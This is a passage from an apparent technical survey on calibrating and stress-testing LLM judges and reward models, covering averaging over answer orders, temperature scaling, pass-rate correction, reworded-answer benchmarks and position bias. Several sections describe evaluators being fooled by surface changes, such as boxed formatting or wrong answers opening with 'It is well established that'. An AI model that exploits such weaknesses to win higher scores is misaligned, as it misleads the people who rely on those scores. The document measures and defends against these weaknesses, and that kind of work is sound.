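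Paraphrases do not have this property. Ten paraphrases of an answer will differ from ten paraphrases of its reworded version, so the two averages will be close but not equal, and someone could still search for wordings with a high average. Scoring ten versions also takes ten times as much compute as scoring one. Averaging cannot add information that the evaluator never used. For example, the box evaluator's average over the boxed and plain versions is 0.6 for every answer.

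Averaging also disturbs calibration. In the two-paragraph case, the average over both orders is 0.7 when both paragraphs are sound, 0.5 when one is, and 0.3 when neither is, while the true frequencies are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The evaluator is perfectly calibrated in each order, but its average is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10.

This always happens when the scores differ. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For two forecasts with equal weights, the proof is short. Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores in the two orders and m their average. Calibration implies that E[Yf₁] = E[f₁²] and E[Yf₂] = E[f₂²], and expanding the squares gives

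E[Ym] − E[m²] = ¼ E[(f₁ − f₂)²].

If m were calibrated, the left-hand side would be zero, so f₁ and f₂ would have to be equal on every input. When they differ, the left-hand side is positive (0.02 in the example), which means the averages vary too little compared with the outcomes. The more sensitive the evaluator is to order, the more underconfident its average becomes.

Recalibration must therefore come after the averaging. In the example, a temperature of about 0.39 turns the averaged scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The new scores are calibrated, and they are still invariant because they depend only on the invariant averages. Calibrating each order separately before averaging would have changed nothing, because the scores for each order were already calibrated.

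Researchers who average the outputs of several neural networks have met the same problem. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found that calibrating each network with a temperature did not calibrate their average, and that the best temperature for the average was consistently lower than those for the individual networks. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls fitting a temperature after averaging "pool-then-calibrate". *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that this method also preserves the average's verdict, whereas applying temperatures before averaging can change it.

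### Which changes preserve what is judged

All this depends on a list of changes that make no difference to merit, and people can disagree about what belongs on the list. Veitch and colleagues accept that each analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. In their reviews example, enthusiasm may also lead a reviewer to write a longer, more detailed review, which makes it more helpful. A predictor that ignored everything enthusiasm affects would lose useful information.

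An evaluator can pass a test for invariance alone by ignoring changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same under edits that preserve the quality being judged, and must change under minimal edits that alter it. For example, if a scientific claim says that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin, deleting "may" or extending the claim to all basins changes what the evidence has to support. A judge that ignored both edits would be stable but useless for detecting overstated claims. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise combines reformatting and paraphrase tests with tests that rewrite a response so that it clearly violates the grading rules.

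Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found the second kind of failure in image classifiers. They built a network that can be run backwards from its internal values to an image, then ran it backwards on the logits from one image combined with all the remaining internal values from another. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. An attack on a conventional network had similar results. They define a change as harmless if an oracle, such as a human judge, gives the same verdict before and after it, so the list of permitted changes depends on the same human judgement as the labels.

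Wrong invariance certainly reduces accuracy. If exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, an evaluator that gives both the same verdict can be right about only one. But wrong invariance need not harm calibration, because an evaluator that assigns both statements a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated over the pair.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the expected calibration error (ECE) of equivariant models. If accuracy is at least m at every level of confidence, then at any confidence p below m the model is underconfident by at least m − p. Averaging these gaps gives a lower bound on the ECE. The bound is zero if the model's confidence never falls below m. In one example, the label depended on which of four items came first but the network ignored their order, and the lower bound was only about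 0.001. The upper bounds are also loose, at 0.7 and 0.9 in two examples with twenty points on a circle.

The harm can be considerable. Berman and colleagues trained a network to ignore the height of points in a three-dimensional spiral and varied how often the label depended on height. When it did for most points, the network's accuracy was below about 70 per cent and its ECE reached 0.25, while an ordinary network was barely affected. They designed the data to produce this effect, so the result doesn't indicate how common it is. Recalibration could reduce the ECE, but it couldn't restore the distinction that the network ignores.

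Some changes to an input preserve the right answer but make the input unlike any the evaluator was tested on. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, consider a classifier that is right about every upright photograph of a car but wrong about upside-down ones. If upside-down photographs never occur naturally, its error on natural data is zero, and no calibration test on that data will reveal the problem. The usual remedy is to add transformed copies to the training data, but Shao et al. prove that if no available model can get both kinds right, this can reduce accuracy on natural inputs in order to improve it on transformed ones.

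An evaluator's confidence may need to change even when the correct verdict does not. *Improving Classifier Confidence Using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations* (Jang, Lee and Weimer, 2020) gives the example of zooming out from a photograph of a dog. The dog becomes harder to recognise, so a good classifier should keep its verdict but lower its confidence. Cutting the reasoning from a written answer might have the same effect, because the final result is just as correct but the evaluator has less evidence to judge it by. In such cases, a test should require the same verdict but not the same score.

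A verdict's sensitivity to small changes can help indicate whether it is right. Jang, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, added random noise to the logits of image classifiers and recorded how often the verdict changed. For one network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, verdicts that the noise did not change were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those it changed. Their method calibrates confidence by lowering it for unstable verdicts, which can produce good calibration without making any verdict more stable.

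Some changes, such as swapping the order of two answers in a prompt, clearly should not alter a judge's verdict. For less clear cases, testers can report results separately. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates rewordings of the grading rules that are certified as equivalent from those that are only nearly equivalent. It also measures how often each judge changes its verdict when the input is identical. If certified rewordings reverse verdicts more often than this background rate, that is evidence of a fault in the judge. Reversals under nearly equivalent rewordings may be correct responses to small differences in meaning.

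## Experiments that recalibrate classifiers and evaluators

In most recalibration experiments, researchers split a set of labelled examples at random, fit a correction to a trained model's outputs on one part, and measure the calibration error on the other. For classifiers, a correction with one or two fitted parameters often removes most of the error. Results for LLM judges and reward models vary more, depending on who supplied the labels and how closely the test data resemble the calibration set.

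### Classifiers

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that different kinds of classifier distort probabilities in different directions. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, produce too few probabilities near 0 and 1, while naive Bayes produces too many because it treats overlapping evidence as independent. Bagged trees, which average trees grown on random resamples of the data, showed neither distortion.

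The direction of the distortion affects the choice of method. If a boosted model predicts 0.3 when the true frequency is 0.1, and 0.7 when it is 0.9, the curve from predicted to true probability is S-shaped and Platt's sigmoid fits it well. For naive Bayes, the curve is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. Isotonic regression or a sigmoid fitted to the logits can take that shape, but a sigmoid fitted to the probabilities can't. After correction, boosted trees, random forests (a variant of bagged trees) and SVMs gave the best probabilities. The boosted trees' raw probabilities had been badly distorted, so poor calibration before correction was no reason to reject a classifier.

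In 2017, Guo and colleagues used deep networks to compare several of the corrections described earlier. In one test, they trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image classifier, on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They fitted each correction on another 5,000 images and measured the ECE on 10,000 more. They did the same with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

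| Correction | ECE, 100 classes | ECE, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 4.60% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 0.83% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 0.88% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 0.58% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 0.81% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 1.00% |

With 100 classes, temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the calibration error, while matrix scaling left the network worse calibrated than before. As expected, 5,000 images were too few to fit matrix scaling's 10,100 parameters. With ten classes, matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, and it did nearly as well as the other methods. Vector scaling learned almost the same multiplier for every class, so it was practically equivalent to temperature scaling.

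Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and data set. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 and gave the lowest ECE of any method in ten. The exception was a set of Reuters news stories, where the ECE was already below 1 per cent and rose slightly.

Larger networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the log loss on the same images got worse, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

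Later work has qualified these results. Berta and colleagues removed much of matrix scaling's disadvantage by adding penalties, and Kumar and colleagues showed that binned figures like those in the table can understate the true error. The more serious limitation is Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on clean images, then tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged versions. Calibration worsened as the damage increased, and temperature scaling lost much of its benefit. Averages of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated, although their calibration also worsened.

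### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges' confidence also significantly overstates how often they are right. The judge in the reliability diagram described earlier is an extreme case of this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured an ECE of 26.7 per cent for the language model Qwen-2.5-32B on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs for testing reward models. A reward model trained to give probabilities over ordered grades had an ECE of 10.6 per cent, and further fine-tuning cut this to 5.2 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 70 to 91 per cent, so much of the improvement in calibration may come from having a better evaluator.

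Preference data sets often list the chosen answer first, which makes every label 1 and distorts the measured ECE of a reward model. Suppose a reward model gives the first answer a 0.77 probability of being preferred in a group of pairs, and people do prefer such answers 77 per cent of the time. If the data set puts the preferred answer first in every pair, the observed frequency in that group is 1, and a well-calibrated model looks underconfident by 0.23. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair a second time with the answers swapped and the label reversed. The group then also includes the pairs in which people preferred the other answer, with label 0, so the observed frequency is 0.77.

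Calibration methods for classifiers are easy to apply to evaluators. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), for example, uses temperature scaling and isotonic regression as baselines for process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution. A process reward model typically has two logits, "good" and "bad", so it works like a two-class classifier.

### Using more than the score

A recalibration function takes only the score as input, so it can't distinguish between two answers that the judge scored the same. Several newer methods base the correction on additional information.

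Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, fitted a linear probe, which is a simple regression on the judge's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probe uses the activations at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right, and is trained to minimise the Brier score. The data were about 22,900 labelled pairs from two parts of one collection: human preferences between chatbot answers, and pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The paper compares the probe with the confidence the judge states and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree. The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the compute that sampling does.

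The table gives the ECE for two of the eight judges. The probe was trained on the first two kinds of data, but not on RewardBench or JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with verifiable answers.

| Test data | Llama 70B: stated | Votes | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
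| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges on JudgeBench, though the difference was negligible for one. On RewardBench, its ECE was higher for all eight. For one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge, the ECE was 0.190 with the probe and 0.007 with stated confidence.

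Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier. The judges are right more often there, so their usual high confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe's confidence is too low. They add that conservative confidence estimates are an advantage where false positives are especially harmful, and that the probe's most confident predictions were more accurate than those of the other methods.

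A change of base rate would also produce this pattern. Suppose a judge is right on 70 per cent of the calibration pairs and 90 per cent of the new ones, and nothing else changes. Elkan's rule then corrects a probe output of 0.8 to 0.94, so the uncorrected probe is underconfident by 0.14. If this is the cause, a few labelled RewardBench pairs would correct most of the miscalibration, and the good result on JudgeBench would have depended partly on how hard the new pairs were.

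*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) fits a small regression model that predicts human scores from the judge's score and its written rationale. Two answers with the same score can then get different predictions if one rationale mentions a serious error and the other a trivial one. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* collects repeated verdicts and uses a small labelled set to learn how to interpret all the votes together, including votes for a tie. A narrow majority with many ties can therefore count as a tie. The method beat ordinary voting on benchmarks for machine translation and reward models.

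*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) maps the judge's overall distribution of scores onto that of human raters, without fitting a model. If the judge's median score is 6 and the human median is 8, a 6 becomes an 8. This corrects a judge that is too strict or uses too narrow a range. But a judge that scored at random would also end up with the human distribution, so matching distributions doesn't show that any particular score is right.

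### Training a judge to predict disagreement

When people disagree about which answer is better, a calibrated judge's confidence should match the share who prefer each one. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to predict the share of raters who would prefer the second answer. Using 50,000 labels for each method, they compared supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each to reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. In reinforcement learning, the reward for predicting a probability p was 1 − (p − y)² for a vote y. This is one minus the Brier score, so predicting the true share maximizes the average reward, even with only one vote per pair. Training on single votes gave better results, probably because they covered ten times as many pairs.

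The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The first row for each model shows the probabilities from its raw logits. The last two columns come from judging each pair in both orders. They give the share of pairs with a consistent verdict and the average difference between the two probabilities for the same answer.

| Model and method | ECE | Agreement with majority | Same verdict in both orders | Difference between orders |
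|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw logits | 0.129 | 81% | 79.6% | 0.191 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 81% | 79.6% | 0.124 |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 0.088 | 87% | 89.3% | 0.103 |
| Qwen, raw logits | 0.210 | 74% | 65.3% | 0.339 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.153 | 74% | 64.9% | 0.195 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.102 | 86% | 90.1% | 0.096 |

Li and colleagues write that their training beat every baseline on every measure, but on Gemma temperature scaling had the lowest ECE. Temperature scaling cut Gemma's calibration error by more than a third but did not change the share of consistent verdicts. On one pair in five, the verdict still depended on which answer came first. The difference in probability between the two answer orders shrank only because all the probabilities moved closer to 0.5.

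Reinforcement learning made the verdicts more consistent, but it changed the evaluator itself. The training data also included every pair in both orders, with the label reversed to match. That alone teaches a model to ignore position, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the Brier reward.

The comparison also included contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labels. It gives the judge an empty input such as "N/A", records which position the judge favours, and removes that preference from later verdicts. This raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65 to 74 per cent on Qwen, but on Gemma it lowered the share from 80 to 70 per cent and increased the ECE. For at least some models, the preference on an empty input apparently does not reliably predict the preference on real answers.

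The votes in this experiment came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues prompted with randomly chosen personas. The ECE therefore measures agreement with Gemini's imitation of a varied population. To check against human judgments, they used 1,000 examples from the PandaLM test set, each labelled by three experts. The Gemma judge trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the human majority 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4. That is a good sign for its verdicts, but Li and colleagues did not measure calibration on the human labels.

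### Whether to keep weak judges

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues for combining all available judges instead of keeping only the most accurate, since even a judge that is usually wrong provides information. Suppose two judges make independent errors, one right 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. If the first picks answer A and the second picks B, both verdicts are evidence for A, and the probability that A is correct is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84. Li proves that when the judges' reliabilities are known, adding a judge never makes the best combined probability worse.

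In practice, users have to estimate each judge's reliability. Li gives a judge that was right on c of n calibration pairs a weight of log[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)]. A judge with 70 right out of 100 gets 0.83, one with 30 right gets −0.83, and one with 50 right gets 0. Li adds up the weighted votes to get the log odds, then applies Platt scaling and beta calibration.

The experiment used four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, including reward models. In each of 100 repetitions, it used half of the pairs for calibration and the other half for testing. The table gives the average log loss.

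| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | All judges | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also needed fewer labels. On RewardBench it reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five best judges needed more than 300.

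These losses are suspiciously low. In a separate test on JudgeBench, adding beta calibration raised the full panel's accuracy on held-out pairs from 74 to 99.9 per cent. In another, it raised a majority vote's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent. Rescaling a single combined score can't normally add that much information. Most likely, nearly all the pairs carried the same label, as in the trap described above, and the correction learned to predict that label every time. A constant prediction of 0.999 would then have a loss of 0.001, lower than either panel's. Isotonic regression reached 0.001 on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting usually raises the loss on held-out pairs. The proof still stands, but the experiment is weak evidence that the advantage remains when users have to estimate the reliabilities.

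Limited labels constrain panels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) considers corrections based on the joint pattern of verdicts. Ten judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 1,024 patterns, so a few hundred labels leave most patterns unobserved, and each additional judge doubles the number of patterns. Li's weights avoid this problem by assuming that the judges err independently, which is doubtful for judges built on the same underlying model. *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates panels to human preferences, suggests that a small panel may often be enough. Six judges did nearly as well as 21 on two of its three data sets, Chatbot Arena and PandaLM, but less well on the third, MT-Bench.

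### Correcting a pass rate

Users often need only the share of a model's answers that are correct, not a probability for each answer. The usual shortcut is to report the share that an LLM judge passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct this figure with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

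The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a fraction θ of the answers are correct, the pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

because the judge passes most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

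Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 70 per cent of a model's answers. The formula gives 0.5/0.7, so about 71.4 per cent are correct. The raw pass rate is close to this figure because the wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers nearly cancel. If only 40 per cent of the answers were correct, the judge would pass 48 per cent, and the raw pass rate would be eight percentage points too high.

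In practice, q₀ and q₁ are estimated from a calibration set with human labels, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 test answers, the raw pass rate of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about 2.8 points. If q₀ and q₁ are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration answers, the corrected figure has a margin of about 7.9 points, which accounts for the uncertainty in both samples. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected 95 per cent intervals contained the truth about 95 per cent of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

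They also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini acted as judge, and a random tenth of the pairs served as the calibration set. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rate for all six chatbots. Its intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 per cent of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

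Someone with 200 human labels could also drop the judge and use the labels directly. If 71.4 per cent of the answers are correct, a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6.3 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. With many labels, an unlimited supply of judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.85. If both are 0.9, using the judge is better when the true share of correct answers is between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

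Unlike a calibrated probability, the pass-rate correction stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When 71.4 per cent of answers are correct, an answer that the judge passes has a 92 per cent chance of being correct. If the share of correct answers falls to 40 per cent, that chance falls to 75 per cent, and a user who still relies on 92 per cent will be overconfident. The same correction formula still converts the new pass rate of 48 per cent to exactly 40 per cent.

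### When the error rates change

Specificity is an average over all the ways in which answers can be wrong. If people start to open wrong answers with "It is well established that", the judge may pass more of them. If specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the pass rate rises from 70 to 78.6 per cent. The old correction, which still assumes a specificity of 0.8, turns that into 83.7 per cent. The true share is still 71.4 per cent, so the raw pass rate is now 7.1 points too high and the corrected one is 12.2 points too high.

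The correction magnifies the error because it divides by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.7 here. J measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and ranges from 0 for a judge that guesses to 1 for a perfect judge. When specificity falls by d, the old correction overstates the share of correct answers by (1 − θ)d/J. For a weaker judge with J = 0.35, the same fall would have caused an error of 24.5 points.

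Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can happen without manipulation. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction uses one set of error rates for both models.

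| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval from −49 to −19. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting each model separately removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. In mathematics, the J values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically equal.

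PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, got the sign right in biology but overstated the difference. It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of the model's own output and adjusts it by a multiple of the change in pass rate:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (pass rate on new answers − pass rate on the sample).

The multiplier λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. In the example with the altered answers, the multiplier that minimises the variance is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 77.3 per cent. That is closer to the truth than 83.7 per cent, but still almost six points too high, because the labelled sample contains no altered answers.

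Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, correcting each group and averaging the results. This would correct for padding if the calibration set included padded answers. As with the weighted version of multicalibration, somebody must know in advance which features affect the judge.

No formula can recover the share of correct answers from the pass rate alone. The pass rate would rise from 70 to 78.6 per cent if the judge's specificity dropped to 0.5, but also if the judge stayed the same and the share of correct answers rose to 83.7 per cent. PPI++ would give an estimate of 77.3 per cent in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

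A random split of the old data can't distinguish them either. It tests whether a correction agrees with the labels on more data of the same kind, and specificity would be about 0.8 in both halves, whatever their size. Labeling 100 of the new answers would distinguish them. If nothing has improved, about 29 of the 100 should be wrong, and the judge would have passed about 14 of those, compared with about six at the old specificity.

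## Experiments that change the input but not its merit

A rise in a judge's pass rate does not show whether the items being judged got better. Testers can remove this ambiguity by changing the items themselves. They take labelled items, apply a change that should not affect merit, and count how many scores move or rankings reverse, compared with a run in which nothing changes. The conclusion depends on whether the change left merit unaffected, which is much clearer for some changes than for others.

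### Reward models on reworded answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the answer pairs in RewardBench with 28 transformations. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks. Others imitate everyday noise through language-model paraphrases, typing errors, and converting text to speech and back. The rest target code, mathematics and safety, for example by renaming the variables in a program. The paper tested ten of the leading reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven score each answer separately, and three read both answers and pick the better one.

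The main measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Wu and colleagues preferred it to raw rewards because few changes preserve merit exactly. Putting quotation marks around an answer doesn't alter its meaning, but a reader might reasonably mark it down for style. If both answers get quotation marks, both rewards should fall equally, and the better answer's should still be higher.

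Accuracy fell substantially in both large and small models, and in many cases it fell below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Random errors could only pull accuracy towards 50 per cent, so in those cases the changes must have favoured the worse answers. Among the seven models that score answers separately, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

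In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's ranking accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, with rewards falling for correct solutions and rising for wrong ones. The swap almost certainly preserved merit, because the format has no bearing on whether an answer is right. This result closely resembles the earlier example of an evaluator that reads only the box, but this model must also have used the content of the solutions, since one that used only the format would have got every swapped pair wrong.

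A strictly increasing recalibration could not change these figures for models that score answers separately. Accuracy would still be 73 per cent even if engineers fitted Platt scaling with a positive slope to the swapped pairs.

Ranking accuracy also misses some effects. It stays the same when one pair goes from right to wrong and another goes from wrong to right, so a drop of 15 points means at least 15 per cent of the rankings reversed. Some transformations barely moved the accuracy but changed the rewards drastically. These changes matter to anyone who compares rewards with a threshold or uses them to train another model.

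Other transformations did damage merit. In one example, the prompt asks for two ocean animals, and the speech software turns the better answer, "Dolphin and shark", into "Dolphin in Shark". It also garbles the worse answer, but not necessarily to the same degree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy transformations may not preserve meaning perfectly. Another transformation adds misleading comments to programs. The programs run exactly as before, but a reviewer could object to the false comments, so a somewhat lower reward would be fair. The figures for such changes probably overstate the models' faults. However, nobody tuned the transformations to a particular model, and Wu and colleagues expect targeted ones to do more harm.

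### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers to open-ended requests. The standard version learned to predict the human rating. A second version also had to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If R is the model's score, s the human rating, y the answer and y′ the paraphrase, it minimised the average of

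(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²,

with α = 10. Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model gives it 3.8 but gives its paraphrase 3.0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4. If the model gave both versions 3.0, the total would fall to 1.0, even though its score for the original would be further from the rating. The penalty can therefore buy consistency at the expense of accuracy.

The table gives the ranking accuracy of both models in per cent.

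| RewardBench category | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Consistency-trained: original | Consistency-trained: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training raised accuracy on the transformed pairs by three to four points in every category except Safety. It lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of pair, and the gap between them shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because it fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety got worse because HelpSteer2 has no examples specifically about safety. They also argue that accuracy on the original pairs partly reflects overfitting to quirks like the boxes, so a drop there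 may not mean the model is worse.

The penalty also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing. In Chat, the drop caused by paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points, and the drop caused by the other transformations shrank from 15.9 to 8.3. In Chat Hard, however, the drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. In every category, using the paraphrases only as extra rated examples helped less than the penalty did.

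*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) warns that a paraphrase can accidentally change the quality of an answer. A reward model trained to treat the two versions alike would then learn to ignore a real difference. The paper's method uses a language model to make an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to score the better version higher. It also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie, because neither answer is useful for that question.

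They tested the method on their reconstruction of reWordBench, which had 23 transformations. In one version of the experiment, accuracy on the transformed pairs was 67.9 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent after standard training, and accuracy on the original pairs was 85.2 per cent, compared with 80.6. Improving robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy on the original pairs. With the method, accuracy was still 17 percentage points lower on the transformed pairs than on the original ones.

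### The order of two answers

Swapping the order of two answers does not change their merit. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and measured how often the verdicts of 16 of them changed after a swap. The median was 9 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human judgments, and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13 per cent on MT-Bench to 38 per cent on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because a judge that can work out the right answer needs other cues less.

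Norman and colleagues also measured each judge's average preference for a position, which is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50 per cent when every pair appears in both orders. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The verdicts of a judge with a low average preference can still be unstable. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 10 per cent of pairs, and whichever comes second on another 10 per cent, swapping the order reverses a fifth of its verdicts, but its average preference is zero.

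Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position preference either. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position preference of all 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect self-agreement. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 1. All these figures were measured with written reasoning switched off in the judges that had it, and Norman and colleagues note that reasoning might change them.

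Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 per cent of the pairs, a Qwen model with four billion parameters on 44 per cent, and Llama 3 8B on 76 per cent.

A judge's position preference can also depend on the task. Norman and colleagues measured Claude Haiku 4.5's position preference on MT-Bench at only 4.1 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which the order affected the result. Haiku chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 of them, and whichever was shown first both times in only one. An offset fitted on MT-Bench would probably have done little to correct this. One fitted on SummEval might have worked well for Haiku, since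 its preference ran almost entirely in one direction. No single offset could have corrected both kinds of error for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which chose the summary shown second both times in 68 comparisons and the one shown first both times in 38.

### Pictures and captions

Developers of image-captioning systems often use automatic metrics that score how well a caption fits a picture without comparing it to a human-written caption. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five such evaluators in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, including CLIPScore, which compares numerical representations of the image and the text, and a judge built on GPT-5.

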